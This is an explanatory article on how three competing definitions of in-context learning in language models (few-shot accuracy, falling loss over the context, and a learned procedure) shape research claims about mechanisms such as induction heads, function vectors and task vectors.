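# Competing definitions of in-context learning and how they shape claims about its mechanism

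## What in-context learning is and the three ways it is defined

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use the text in its prompt to do better at what follows, without any change to its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes. If a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, the model often completes the last one correctly. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3. Before then, adapting a model to a new task typically meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and retraining it.

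Researchers agree that a model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes in-context learning from training on this basis, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as learning during inference, while the model is in use. But researchers use the term in three ways. Some mean accuracy on tasks demonstrated with a few examples. Some mean prediction error that falls as the model gets further into a text. Others mean a procedure that the network acquires in training and uses to learn from examples. Research groups that attribute in-context learning to different parts of the network have often started from different definitions.

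### Basic concepts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their web text. In next-token prediction, a model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model learns to do this in the main stage of training, when developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust its weights so that the tokens that come next in the text receive higher probability.

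Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For a single token it is −ln p, in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is one half, and 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred.

A token's context position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start, so the token at position 500 has 499 tokens before it. The prompt is the text a user supplies before the model begins to write. It must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens.

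Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for such models in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer is a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024). Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in the probabilities for the next token. So much research on in-context learning concerns attention heads because nothing else in the network can bring information from an example in the prompt to the position where the answer has to appear.

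Researchers find out what a head does by disabling it and seeing what the model loses, a method called ablation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs. The choice matters because a head may add roughly the same quantity whatever the input. Later layers come to depend on that constant, so setting it to zero can badly damage the model even if the head carried no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies.

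### One prompt under three definitions

Take the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

Under the few-shot definition, a model learns in context to the extent that it answers correctly on a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Here, the correct answer is "Cairo". Because a single prompt is weak evidence, experimenters run many and report few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers. For example, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested their models on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contained ten worked pairs and one open query.

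A model given examples in its prompt can score highly mainly because of what it already knew. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with no examples. It answered 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The examples therefore added about seven points, and most of the remaining score came from knowledge that the model already had and could use with only an instruction.

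On the falling-loss definition, a model learns in context to the extent that it predicts late tokens in ordinary text better than early ones. The capitals prompt, at about a dozen tokens, is far too short to test this, but it illustrates the idea. "Athens" is hard to predict after "Greece:" because almost anything might follow. "Beijing" is easier to predict after "China:", and by "Egypt:" the pattern is clear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.02 given only "Egypt:" and 0.9 after the two pairs. The loss on that token then drops from 3.9 nats to 0.1. The falling-loss definition concerns such drops averaged over thousands of ordinary documents, in which lists of capitals are rare and most of the gain presumably comes from simpler cues, such as a recurring name, a topic that has become clear, or a consistent style.

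Any competent predictor's loss should fall somewhat as the context grows, so the interesting quantity is how much it falls. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the next token cannot increase, on average, as more of the preceding text becomes known.

Loss can also change on a single answer while accuracy stays the same. If the correct answer, "Cairo", has a probability of 0.3 and no other token has a higher one, the model's top choice is already correct. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss from 1.2 nats to 0.1 but doesn't change the accuracy.

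Under the learned-procedure definition, a model learns in context if training has given it a procedure for learning from examples and it runs that procedure during the forward pass. Correctly answering "Cairo" doesn't show that a model does this. The prompt doesn't give the capital of Egypt, so the model must have stored that fact during training, and the two example pairs can only have indicated which stored relation to use. An invented mapping is a better test. In "Greece: wug, China: zop, France: wug, Japan: zop, Italy:", the natural answer is "wug", because the European countries are paired with "wug" and the Asian countries with "zop". The model still needs to know where Italy is, but the link between continents and nonsense words is nowhere in its training text, so a model that could only look up familiar tasks would not find this one.

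A correct answer on an invented mapping doesn't fully show how the model produced it. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats a task as a hidden rule c that turns each input x into an output y = c(x), and distinguishes using the examples to produce the output for a new input from using them to recover c itself. This distinction is useful, but a model might follow a rule internally without being able to put it into words, so a failure to state the rule is weak evidence that the model never found it.

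The same model can therefore do well by one of the three definitions and poorly by another. A model that recognises the pattern "country, then capital" and retrieves the answer does well on the few-shot definition but may have no general procedure for learning new mappings. A model that is very good at repeating names from earlier in a document shows a large fall in loss but could still fail on capitals, because the answer does not appear earlier in the text.

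### Where the definitions come from

The falling-loss idea is slightly older in this literature. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a study of how loss depends on model size, data and computing power. In an appendix, they plotted the loss at each position of a 1,024-token context window and found that it falls as a power law, steeply at first and then more slowly. Larger models improved faster at early positions, which Kaplan and colleagues took to suggest that these models detect patterns from less context. LSTMs, an older type of network, did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones.

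All ten people who wrote the scaling study also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which followed in May 2020. The few-shot definition comes from this paper, as does much of the vocabulary for the learned-procedure definition. Brown and colleagues measured in-context learning by giving GPT-3 examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, and scoring its answers. They explained the term through meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which training is a slow outer loop that gives the model general skills and in-context learning is the fast inner loop within a forward pass. In a footnote, they wrote that their terms should stay neutral on whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. The strict form of the learned-procedure definition drops this neutrality.

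Two years later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared the few-shot and falling-loss conceptions in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and called them "importantly different". They described the few-shot conception as a micro perspective, concerned with particular tasks, and falling loss as a macro perspective. They chose falling loss because it was more general and let them measure a model's overall ability to learn from context without depending on their own selection of tasks. They conceded that it does not isolate any specific behaviour of interest. They also said that overall loss correlates, on average, with performance on particular tasks. If that correlation is close enough, the choice between the two conceptions is a matter of convenience, but otherwise an explanation of falling loss may leave few-shot accuracy unexplained.

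Researchers have not settled on one definition since. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any use of context that non-trivially lowers later loss as a kind of in-context learning, including following an instruction, playing a role or working out what a pronoun refers to. It treats few-shot learning as a relatively narrow subset, and it also requires that the ability come from training across many varied sequences, so its definition combines falling loss with meta-learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats the few-shot definition as the traditional one and the phenomenon as wider. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still defines in-context learning as learning tasks from a few demonstrations.

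Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) probably use the term most broadly, in *Nested Learning*. They complain that later work narrowed a general idea to transformers trained on next-token prediction, and they return to defining in-context learning as any ability of a model to adapt to a given context. They then argue that the main stage of training is itself in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. This drops even the condition that the weights stay fixed. Such a broad definition may be useful for designing new architectures, which is their aim, but it is little help in identifying which attention heads make a model answer "Cairo".

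### Definition, measure and mechanism

Much of the confusion comes from treating a definition, a measure and a mechanism as the same thing. A definition specifies what counts as in-context learning, a measure is the number an experimenter computes, and a mechanism is whatever inside the network produces the behaviour.

The same definition can be measured in different ways. Under the falling-loss definition, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt renamed the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues said they chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and that other choices did not change their conclusions. Under the few-shot definition, an experimenter must similarly choose the tasks and the number of examples, and here the choice of tasks could matter a great deal.

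Claims about mechanism depend in turn on how in-context learning is measured. An ablation experiment disables some attention heads and tracks a metric. If the metric falls, the experiment by itself shows only that those heads contributed to whatever the metric measures.

Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning separately from induction heads, the attention heads they proposed as its main mechanism. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. They identified these heads by a narrow test, their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and then argued separately that the same heads account for most of the fall in loss. If they had defined in-context learning as whatever induction heads do, their claim would have been true by definition and uninformative. The learned-procedure definition is more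 prone to this circularity than the other two because it includes a claim about the network's internals. Anyone who uses it needs evidence of the procedure itself, or at least of behaviour that only such a procedure could produce.

Studies that disagree about the mechanism of in-context learning may be explaining different things. Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Induction heads mattered little for accuracy once they were separated from function vector heads, but they had the larger effect on the token-loss difference in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of metric explains much of the apparent conflict with earlier work, but they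 also identify two other factors. Heads that score high as induction heads also tend to score high as function vector heads, which earlier ablations had not controlled for, and the gap between the two kinds in their effect on accuracy widens as models grow. Disagreements that rest on these two factors would remain even if everyone defined in-context learning the same way.

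## Few-shot accuracy as the definition

The few-shot definition describes the ability that drew attention to GPT-3. A lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th would have drawn far less. Most later papers also use the few-shot definition, and Yin and Steinhardt adopt it because it is "the most standard in the literature".

The definition also lets an experimenter study one behaviour at a time, because a few-shot score measures performance on a chosen task, whereas an average fall in loss mixes many behaviours. For example, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides its tasks into extractive and abstractive ones. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to pick it out, such as the one animal in a list of fruits. In an abstractive task, the answer is not in the prompt, as with "Cairo" after "Egypt:".

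A few-shot prompt usually has a single correct answer, so researchers can measure how the probability of that answer changes when they alter the network. Researchers who define in-context learning as few-shot accuracy have relied on this measurement to search for its mechanism.

### The GPT-3 evaluation

Brown and colleagues tested their models in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained an instruction in plain language and no examples. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit in the context window. For each test question, they drew the examples at random from the task's training set.

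Brown and colleagues tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On average over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from examples. This was especially clear on an artificial task, removing random symbols from a word, where larger models' accuracy rose more steeply as the number of examples increased. They suggested that larger models are perhaps better meta-learners, and warned against treating the 42-benchmark average as a rigorous measure.

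This finding was about one family of models in 2020. The trend can't continue indefinitely on any fixed set of tasks, because a model that already answers 95% of the questions from an instruction alone can gain at most five percentage points from examples.

Examples can also lower accuracy. LAMBADA is a benchmark in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Few-shot prompts lowered the smallest model's performance on it by almost 20%, but raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. With one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none. Brown and colleagues thought the examples helped partly by showing that the answer had to be exactly one word. But their zero-shot prompts for LAMBADA had a different format from the one-shot and few-shot prompts, so the comparison changes the wording as well as the number of examples.

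### Choices inside the measure

The most important choice is between raw accuracy and the gain over zero-shot. Take two models with these invented scores on the same task:

| Model | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with ten examples | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 60% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 43% |

Model A has higher raw accuracy, while model B has a larger gain. Model A also stopped making a larger share of its mistakes. Users care about raw accuracy. Gain is closer to the general idea of in-context learning, an improvement that comes from the prompt, but it penalises models that started out good.

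GPT-3's results show the same reversal between datasets. With examples in the prompt, it scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and 71.2% and 41.5% on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, two sets of factual questions. Its gains over zero-shot accuracy were in the opposite order, at 0.4, 6.9 and 27.1 points.

The gain also depends on what "zero-shot" means. Brown and colleagues used it to mean an instruction without examples, but some later researchers give the model only the query. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a query followed by an arrow. With that prompt, LLaMA 7B never converted a capital letter to lower case, but with examples it always did. Examples raised its accuracy at naming the first item of a list from 87% to 100%. The gains were therefore 100 points and 13 points, although the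 final scores were equal. The zero on the letter task presumably reflects a missing instruction rather than a missing ability, since a capital A followed by an arrow doesn't indicate that the answer should be lower case.

Experimenters also choose the number of examples. Brown and colleagues found that more examples usually helped, but not always. When they had separate development data, they tried several numbers and kept the best. Yin and Steinhardt always used ten. Using a fixed number makes models easier to compare, but it may understate the ability of a model that needs more examples.

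Scoring methods also vary. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, usually after adjusting for length. This is easier than producing the answer, since random guessing among four options scores 25%. Where the model had to write its own answer, they used exact match or a measure of partial overlap, depending on the dataset. In two-way classification, they gave the labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, so that the model could use what it had learned about those words. Todd and colleagues required the first token of the correct answer to be the model's most probable token out of its whole vocabulary, and did not check any later tokens.

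Finally, the experimenter has to choose the tasks. Capitals, plurals and translations are convenient because they have short, unambiguous answers, but language models already learn them in ordinary training. Most of the evidence about mechanism under the few-shot definition comes from tasks like these.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on many few-shot prompts for antonyms and averaged the vector at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average at the same place in a new prompt with no examples, GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore carried information about the task. They then examined the attention heads to find where that information came from.

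For each task t, they ran the model on intact ten-example prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. Call this average āₜ for a head a. They then built prompts with shuffled labels, such as "Greece: Lima, China: Athens, Peru: Beijing, Egypt:", where the pairs no longer follow a consistent rule and the model is less likely to answer "Cairo". Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt while replacing the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Yin and Steinhardt call the result the function vector score, or FV score:

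FV score of a = P(y | p̃, a := āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the correct answer, and a := āₜ means the average has replaced the head's own output. For example, if the probability of "Cairo" rose from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's score on that prompt would be 0.06. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives each head one overall score.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues scored them on 18 abstractive tasks and kept the top ten, which were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the outputs of the worked examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

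vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the chosen heads

The chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their averages differ. To apply the vector, the experimenter gives the model a query with no examples, such as "Q: Egypt A:", and adds vₜ to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network. The remaining layers then run as usual.

On six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals), the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5%. It raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, which is more than ten times larger, from 8.2% to 83.8%. On prompts with shuffled labels, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead, as in the first experiment, brought GPT-J to only 9.5% on bare queries, so selecting heads made a large difference.

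These percentages cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers. Todd and colleagues report similar effects without this filter. Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. The vector for capitals reached 83.2%, while the one for past tense reached only 19.7%. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment, athletes' sports and lower-casing had little effect. The vectors also worked on extractive tasks, although Todd and colleagues had chosen the heads using abstractive tasks.

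Antonyms show that a function vector isn't just an offset between words. The same offset v would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". If w + v = w′ and w′ + v = w, then 2v = 0, so v is zero and adding it changes nothing.

A more serious possibility is that the vector raises the probability of a whole class of words, such as city names, and the query determines which of them the model picks. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing other vectors that favoured the same top 100 words. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals, where results varied widely between runs. A good part of the effect on capitals may therefore come from making city names more likely.

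The vectors also stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. This suggests that a function vector triggers computation in the layers that follow rather than carrying out the task itself. They describe function vectors as references to functions, just as a computer program can refer to a procedure defined elsewhere.

Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Given a list of countries, for example, a model might have to copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last", added "capital of the first" and subtracted "copy the first". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten worked examples. The same method largely failed for antonyms and for translation into French.

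### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues found a closely related effect independently, in the same month. They asked whether few-shot learning splits into two steps, one that turns the examples S into a vector θ and one that applies θ to the query x:

T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

T is the ordinary run of the model on the examples and the query, and f is a run on the query alone, with θ inserted. The two need not agree in a transformer, because later layers can attend to the examples as well as to the query.

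To stop θ from depending on the real query, Hendel and colleagues put a dummy query after the examples and took the final arrow's hidden state at an intermediate layer as θ. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without any examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at that layer with θ. Todd and colleagues add a sum of selected head outputs to the hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the whole state, so they don't need to identify any heads.

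Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept around 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10–20% without examples or the task vector. The procedure occasionally did better than the examples, as when GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 100% of the time with the task vector and 86% with examples. It did poorly on translation into Spanish with Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, where accuracy was 26%, compared with 76% with examples.

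Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector conflicts with the prompt. The prompt showed examples of one task, such as putting verbs into the past tense, while the inserted vector came from another, such as adding "-ing". On three such pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77–95% of the time. They conclude that the model mainly relies on the task vector and largely disregards the examples once it has one. That seems somewhat too strong, because the experiment shows only that an inserted vector can override the examples. In an ordinary run, where the two agree, the later layers could still be using both.

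The FV score has a similar limit because it measures what a head can restore, not whether the model depends on that head. Testing that dependence calls for ablation, as in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

### Later tests of the mechanism

Both 2023 studies used short, simple tasks and a handful of models. To check whether the results hold more widely, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks of the same kinds with up to 36 models from 14 families, searching every layer for the best place to insert the vector. The results varied greatly, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions about how far such mechanisms generalise across transformers.

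But a model that can't be steered with a single vector may still represent the task internally. The information could be spread over several layers or positions, so a single insertion would not reproduce it. The failures are stronger evidence against the claim that function vectors work universally than against task representations in general.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimated what each head would contribute given the model's average attention over a large body of text, then selected the heads whose contributions differed most from this estimate. Vectors built from those differences worked about as well as vectors built from heads chosen in the usual way, and the selection needed only one forward pass. This independent result makes it less likely that function vectors are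 a by-product of the shuffled-label procedure.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested newer models of seven to nine billion parameters on 12 tasks, with eight phrasings of each. It computed the vectors differently, as the average hidden state on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without. For the tasks that worked best, a vector taken from one phrasing lost less than ten points of accuracy on the others. Vectors for the past tense reached 82–98% accuracy, while those for spelling a word backwards never exceeded about 39%. These figures are somewhat generous because they are the best results over all layers and intervention strengths.

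He also found that the vectors worked best where the model already did well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with the vector. Nadaf takes this to confirm that function vectors redirect existing abilities and don't teach new ones. Some of this correlation is expected, because his zero-shot prompts named the task, and a model that can already answer will mostly still answer correctly with the vector added. The conclusion is still plausible. Accuracy with the vector on naming a thing's category reached 90% in one base model and under 9% in another, which is hard to explain if the vector itself supplied the ability.

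Hendel and colleagues said they could not explain how the network forms these vectors, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the process as poorly understood. It conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed if it beats zero-shot performance and comes close to few-shot performance. By that standard, the function vector for Llama 2 70B does fairly well, while GPT-J's is borderline because it recovers a little over half of what the examples achieve.

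### Separating the prompt from prior knowledge

The main objection to the few-shot definition is that accuracy mixes what the prompt contributed with what the model already knew, as GPT-3's TriviaQA scores illustrate. Research on function vectors strengthens this objection. The vector for capitals is the same whichever country is in the query, so it can't contain a specific answer such as "Cairo", and a high score on capitals largely measures the model's existing knowledge of geography.

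Defenders of the definition can reply that this is a problem of experimental design, and that suitable controls can separate the two contributions. In the data from Todd and colleagues, the filter kept only queries that GPT-J answered correctly with ten intact examples. On those queries, it scored 39.1% with shuffled labels and 5.5% with the bare query. So of the roughly 95 points that the examples added, about 34 came from what shuffled examples still provide, such as the format and the kind of word expected, and about 61 depended on correct pairs. The split is only approximate, since the filter favors intact examples. Shuffling also leaves some of the task visible, because a list of countries with the wrong capitals still suggests that the answer should be a capital.

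Few-shot accuracy can also understate a model's ability. GPT-J named the capital of the last country in a list more accurately with the combined vector than with ten examples.

These controls measure how much the prompt helped, but not whether the model learned a rule from it or identified one it already knew from training. Experiments with random labels address the same question. Testing this requires unfamiliar tasks, like the mapping of countries to "wug" and "zop". Brown and colleagues included a few, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. The two 2023 studies relied mostly on familiar tasks, so they give little evidence on whether the same vectors would encode a rule new to the model.

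## Falling loss over the context as the definition

Measuring few-shot accuracy requires choosing tasks to represent what a model can pick up from its prompt, and most of the function-vector results come from short, familiar ones, such as naming capitals or antonyms. The falling-loss definition avoids that choice, because an experimenter can measure how much the loss falls over the context on ordinary text.

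The definition also covers uses of context that no list of tasks would include. The opening of a document may show that it is in French, that it is a legal contract, or that its writer never uses capital letters, and each of these makes later tokens easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues wanted the definition to cover every way a model adapts to its context, whether or not the context resembles repeated examples of a task. Lampinen and colleagues later kept this breadth in their own definition.

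Falling loss is also easy to follow throughout training. A two-layer model, or a large model early in its training, will fail most few-shot prompts, so accuracy is little help in tracking what it is beginning to learn. Loss can be computed for any model at any moment, and it reflects small changes. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each of their small models during training and computed each snapshot's loss at every position on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. Training also minimises loss, so the measure doesn't depend on a test that someone designed afterwards.

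### Loss by position

Kaplan and colleagues' power law describes a model at the end of training. They also tracked the loss at each position during training and found that the model learned short-range information first and longer-range correlations later. In the finished models, loss improved steadily with model size at every position except the first, where there is no context.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained models on contexts of only eight tokens. At very early positions, even modestly sized ones could beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts. They explain that a model trained on eight-token contexts can devote all its capacity to predicting those first eight positions. Good prediction at the start of a text therefore competes for capacity, to some extent, with good prediction later on. A model can show a larger fall in loss by being worse at the start, which affects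 any measure based on that fall.

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether the power law came from correlations in language or from the architecture and the training method. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) suggests that it came from the data. In language and video, loss followed a power law plus a constant as the context grew. In images it did not, and was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. A model that processes an image row by row has much more context at the centre than near the top, but it predicts the centre badly, presumably because the subject is usually there, so more context doesn't guarantee lower loss if the later part of the data is harder to predict.

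### The token-loss difference

A whole curve is awkward to compare across many models and snapshots, so Olsson and colleagues reduced it to one number. If L(t) is the average loss at position t, then:

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

If a model's average loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 nats at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats. Since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

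The sign often causes confusion. Olsson and colleagues defined their "in-context learning score" as L(500) − L(50), which is negative for a model that benefits from context, but they also described the amount of in-context learning as a positive 0.4 nats. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) keeps the original sign, so a more negative score is better, and averages over 100,000 rows of text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) use the positive sign and average the loss over positions 40 to 60 and over positions 490 to 510, so an unusual value at a single position has less effect.

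Olsson and colleagues say they chose the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrarily". They picked the 50th because a text has usually established basics such as its language and document type by then, and the 500th because it is near the end of their 512-token test texts. To check whether the choice mattered, they recomputed the score for their larger models, using the last token of an 8,192-token context as the end point and various earlier tokens as the starting point. The models' scores still differed only slightly from one another.

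The 50th and 500th tokens of a text are different tokens, so the difference between their losses isolates the benefit of context only if neither position is harder to predict for some other reason. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* defines the benefit more directly, by keeping the target token fixed and comparing the loss with n preceding tokens to the loss with n − 1. It relates this quantity to the loss at successive positions by assuming that the text is stationary, meaning that any given run of tokens is equally likely to occur at any position. Real documents are only roughly stationary, since titles come at the start and references at the end. Taking the test passages from random places in longer documents should reduce the problem.

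### Why a good predictor must show falling loss

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that falling loss follows from the training objective. Their argument uses the entropy of the token at position t given everything before it, written here as h(t). This entropy is the average loss of the best possible predictor at that position.

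No model can have an average loss below h(t) at position t, and a model reaches h(t) only if its probabilities match those of the source. For a stationary source, h(t) also cannot rise as t grows. The step from the second token to the third shows why:

h(3) = H(X₃ | X₁, X₂) ≤ H(X₃ | X₂) = H(X₂ | X₁) = h(2)

Here H(X₃ | X₂) is the entropy of the third token given only the second. The inequality holds because the best predictor can always ignore the first token, so having it cannot make predictions worse on average. The equality after it holds because the source is stationary, so a pair of neighbouring tokens has the same statistics wherever it occurs. The same reasoning applies at every later position.

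Training pushes the model's loss at each position down towards h(t), so the loss of a well-trained model approaches a curve that can only fall or stay flat. The argument doesn't depend on attention heads or any other feature of transformers, so it applies equally to LSTMs and to any other network that learns to predict the next token well.

One example from Riechers and colleagues is a source with two biased coins. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. For each sequence, someone picks one of the coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The predictor knows all this from training but doesn't know which coin is in use. Losses are in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats.

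Before the first toss, the two coins are equally likely, so the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. Suppose the first toss is heads. The probability that the coin is the one favouring heads is now 0.9, and the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss is then:

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.68 bits

By symmetry, it is the same if the first toss is tails. The expected loss is about 0.59 bits on the third toss and 0.53 on the fourth, and it tends to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a single toss of a known coin. The predictor infers from the context which coin is being tossed, without any change to its weights, and the falling-loss definition counts this as in-context learning.

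The loss falls on average, but not in every sequence. After heads and then tails, for example, the predictor again assigns equal probability to both coins, and its expected loss returns to 1 bit.

If the training data came from only one biased coin, the loss would not fall over the context, because the network would store the bias in its weights and earlier tosses would not help it predict the next one. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of this kind and on several more complicated ones, and in each case the loss by position converged to the curve they had calculated in advance. For a source that never produces two 1s in a row, for example, the loss drops after a single token and then stays level, because only the previous token helps predict the next one.

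Ordinary text is more like the bag of coins. Each document comes from one of a huge number of sources, with its own language, subject and author, and the reader has to work out which. Riechers and colleagues show that with many coins, the average loss after t tosses is about 1/(2t) nats above its final value, so doubling the tosses halves the excess. This is a power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues observed, and it comes entirely from uncertainty about the source. Nested structures such as brackets can also produce a power law. Natural language has both nested structure and uncertainty about the source, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which kind of information a model is using.

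Even when average loss falls over the context, loss on a particular source can rise at first. Suppose a network is trained on three coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and tested only on the fair one. Its loss starts at 1 bit, the lowest possible value for a fair coin. After a first toss of heads, it gives more weight to the coin that favours heads and predicts another head with probability 0.58, which raises its expected loss to about 1.02 bits. It settles on the fair coin only after more tosses. Few-shot accuracy sometimes shows a similar pattern. GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, although the cause may have been quite different.

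### How surprising the ability is

Riechers and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not "an exotic emergent property" of large language models. This seems right under the falling-loss definition. If in-context learning means that later tokens are easier to predict, then any network that has learned to predict varied text well will have it, and its existence needs no special theory. Olsson and colleagues had already made part of this point, writing that using earlier tokens to predict later ones is in some sense what a sequence model is for. They thought it worth studying separately because, once a model does it well enough, people can use it to specify tasks and give instructions.

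The argument shows which direction the curve takes for a near-perfect predictor, but not how much a real network gains from context. In the experiments by Olsson and colleagues, a single-layer transformer gained little from context even though it had trained on the same text as deeper models, and the LSTMs tested by Kaplan and colleagues fell behind transformers at late positions. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on architecture, though the way the ability develops may depend on it less than one might expect. Riechers and colleagues built a toy text in which "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley" in some documents and always by "Wonka" in others. On this text, a recurrent network called a GRU showed the same bump in training loss as a transformer. Olsson and colleagues had associated that bump with induction heads.

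The argument also covers only contexts that resemble the training data, as Riechers and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show whether a model that predicts web pages well can handle a prompt such as "Greece: wug, China: zop". GPT-3's few-shot results were surprising largely because nobody had trained it on those tests, and the argument does little to make them less surprising. However, lists of paired items do occur on web pages, so it is hard to say how unusual a few-shot prompt is for a model.

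### Equal scores for unequal models

The token-loss difference hardly varies between models. Olsson and colleagues found that it was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 within a short period, and then stayed there. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, which is surprising because the larger model is much better at few-shot tasks.

The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins at the 50th. After that, large and small models improved by roughly the same amount, and around the 100th token the small ones improved very slightly faster. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may need less from the context because they have already learned more about the world. A model that has learned the Harry Potter books, for instance,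 may predict "Hogwarts" after a few words of the opening, while a small model can predict it only after the name has appeared.

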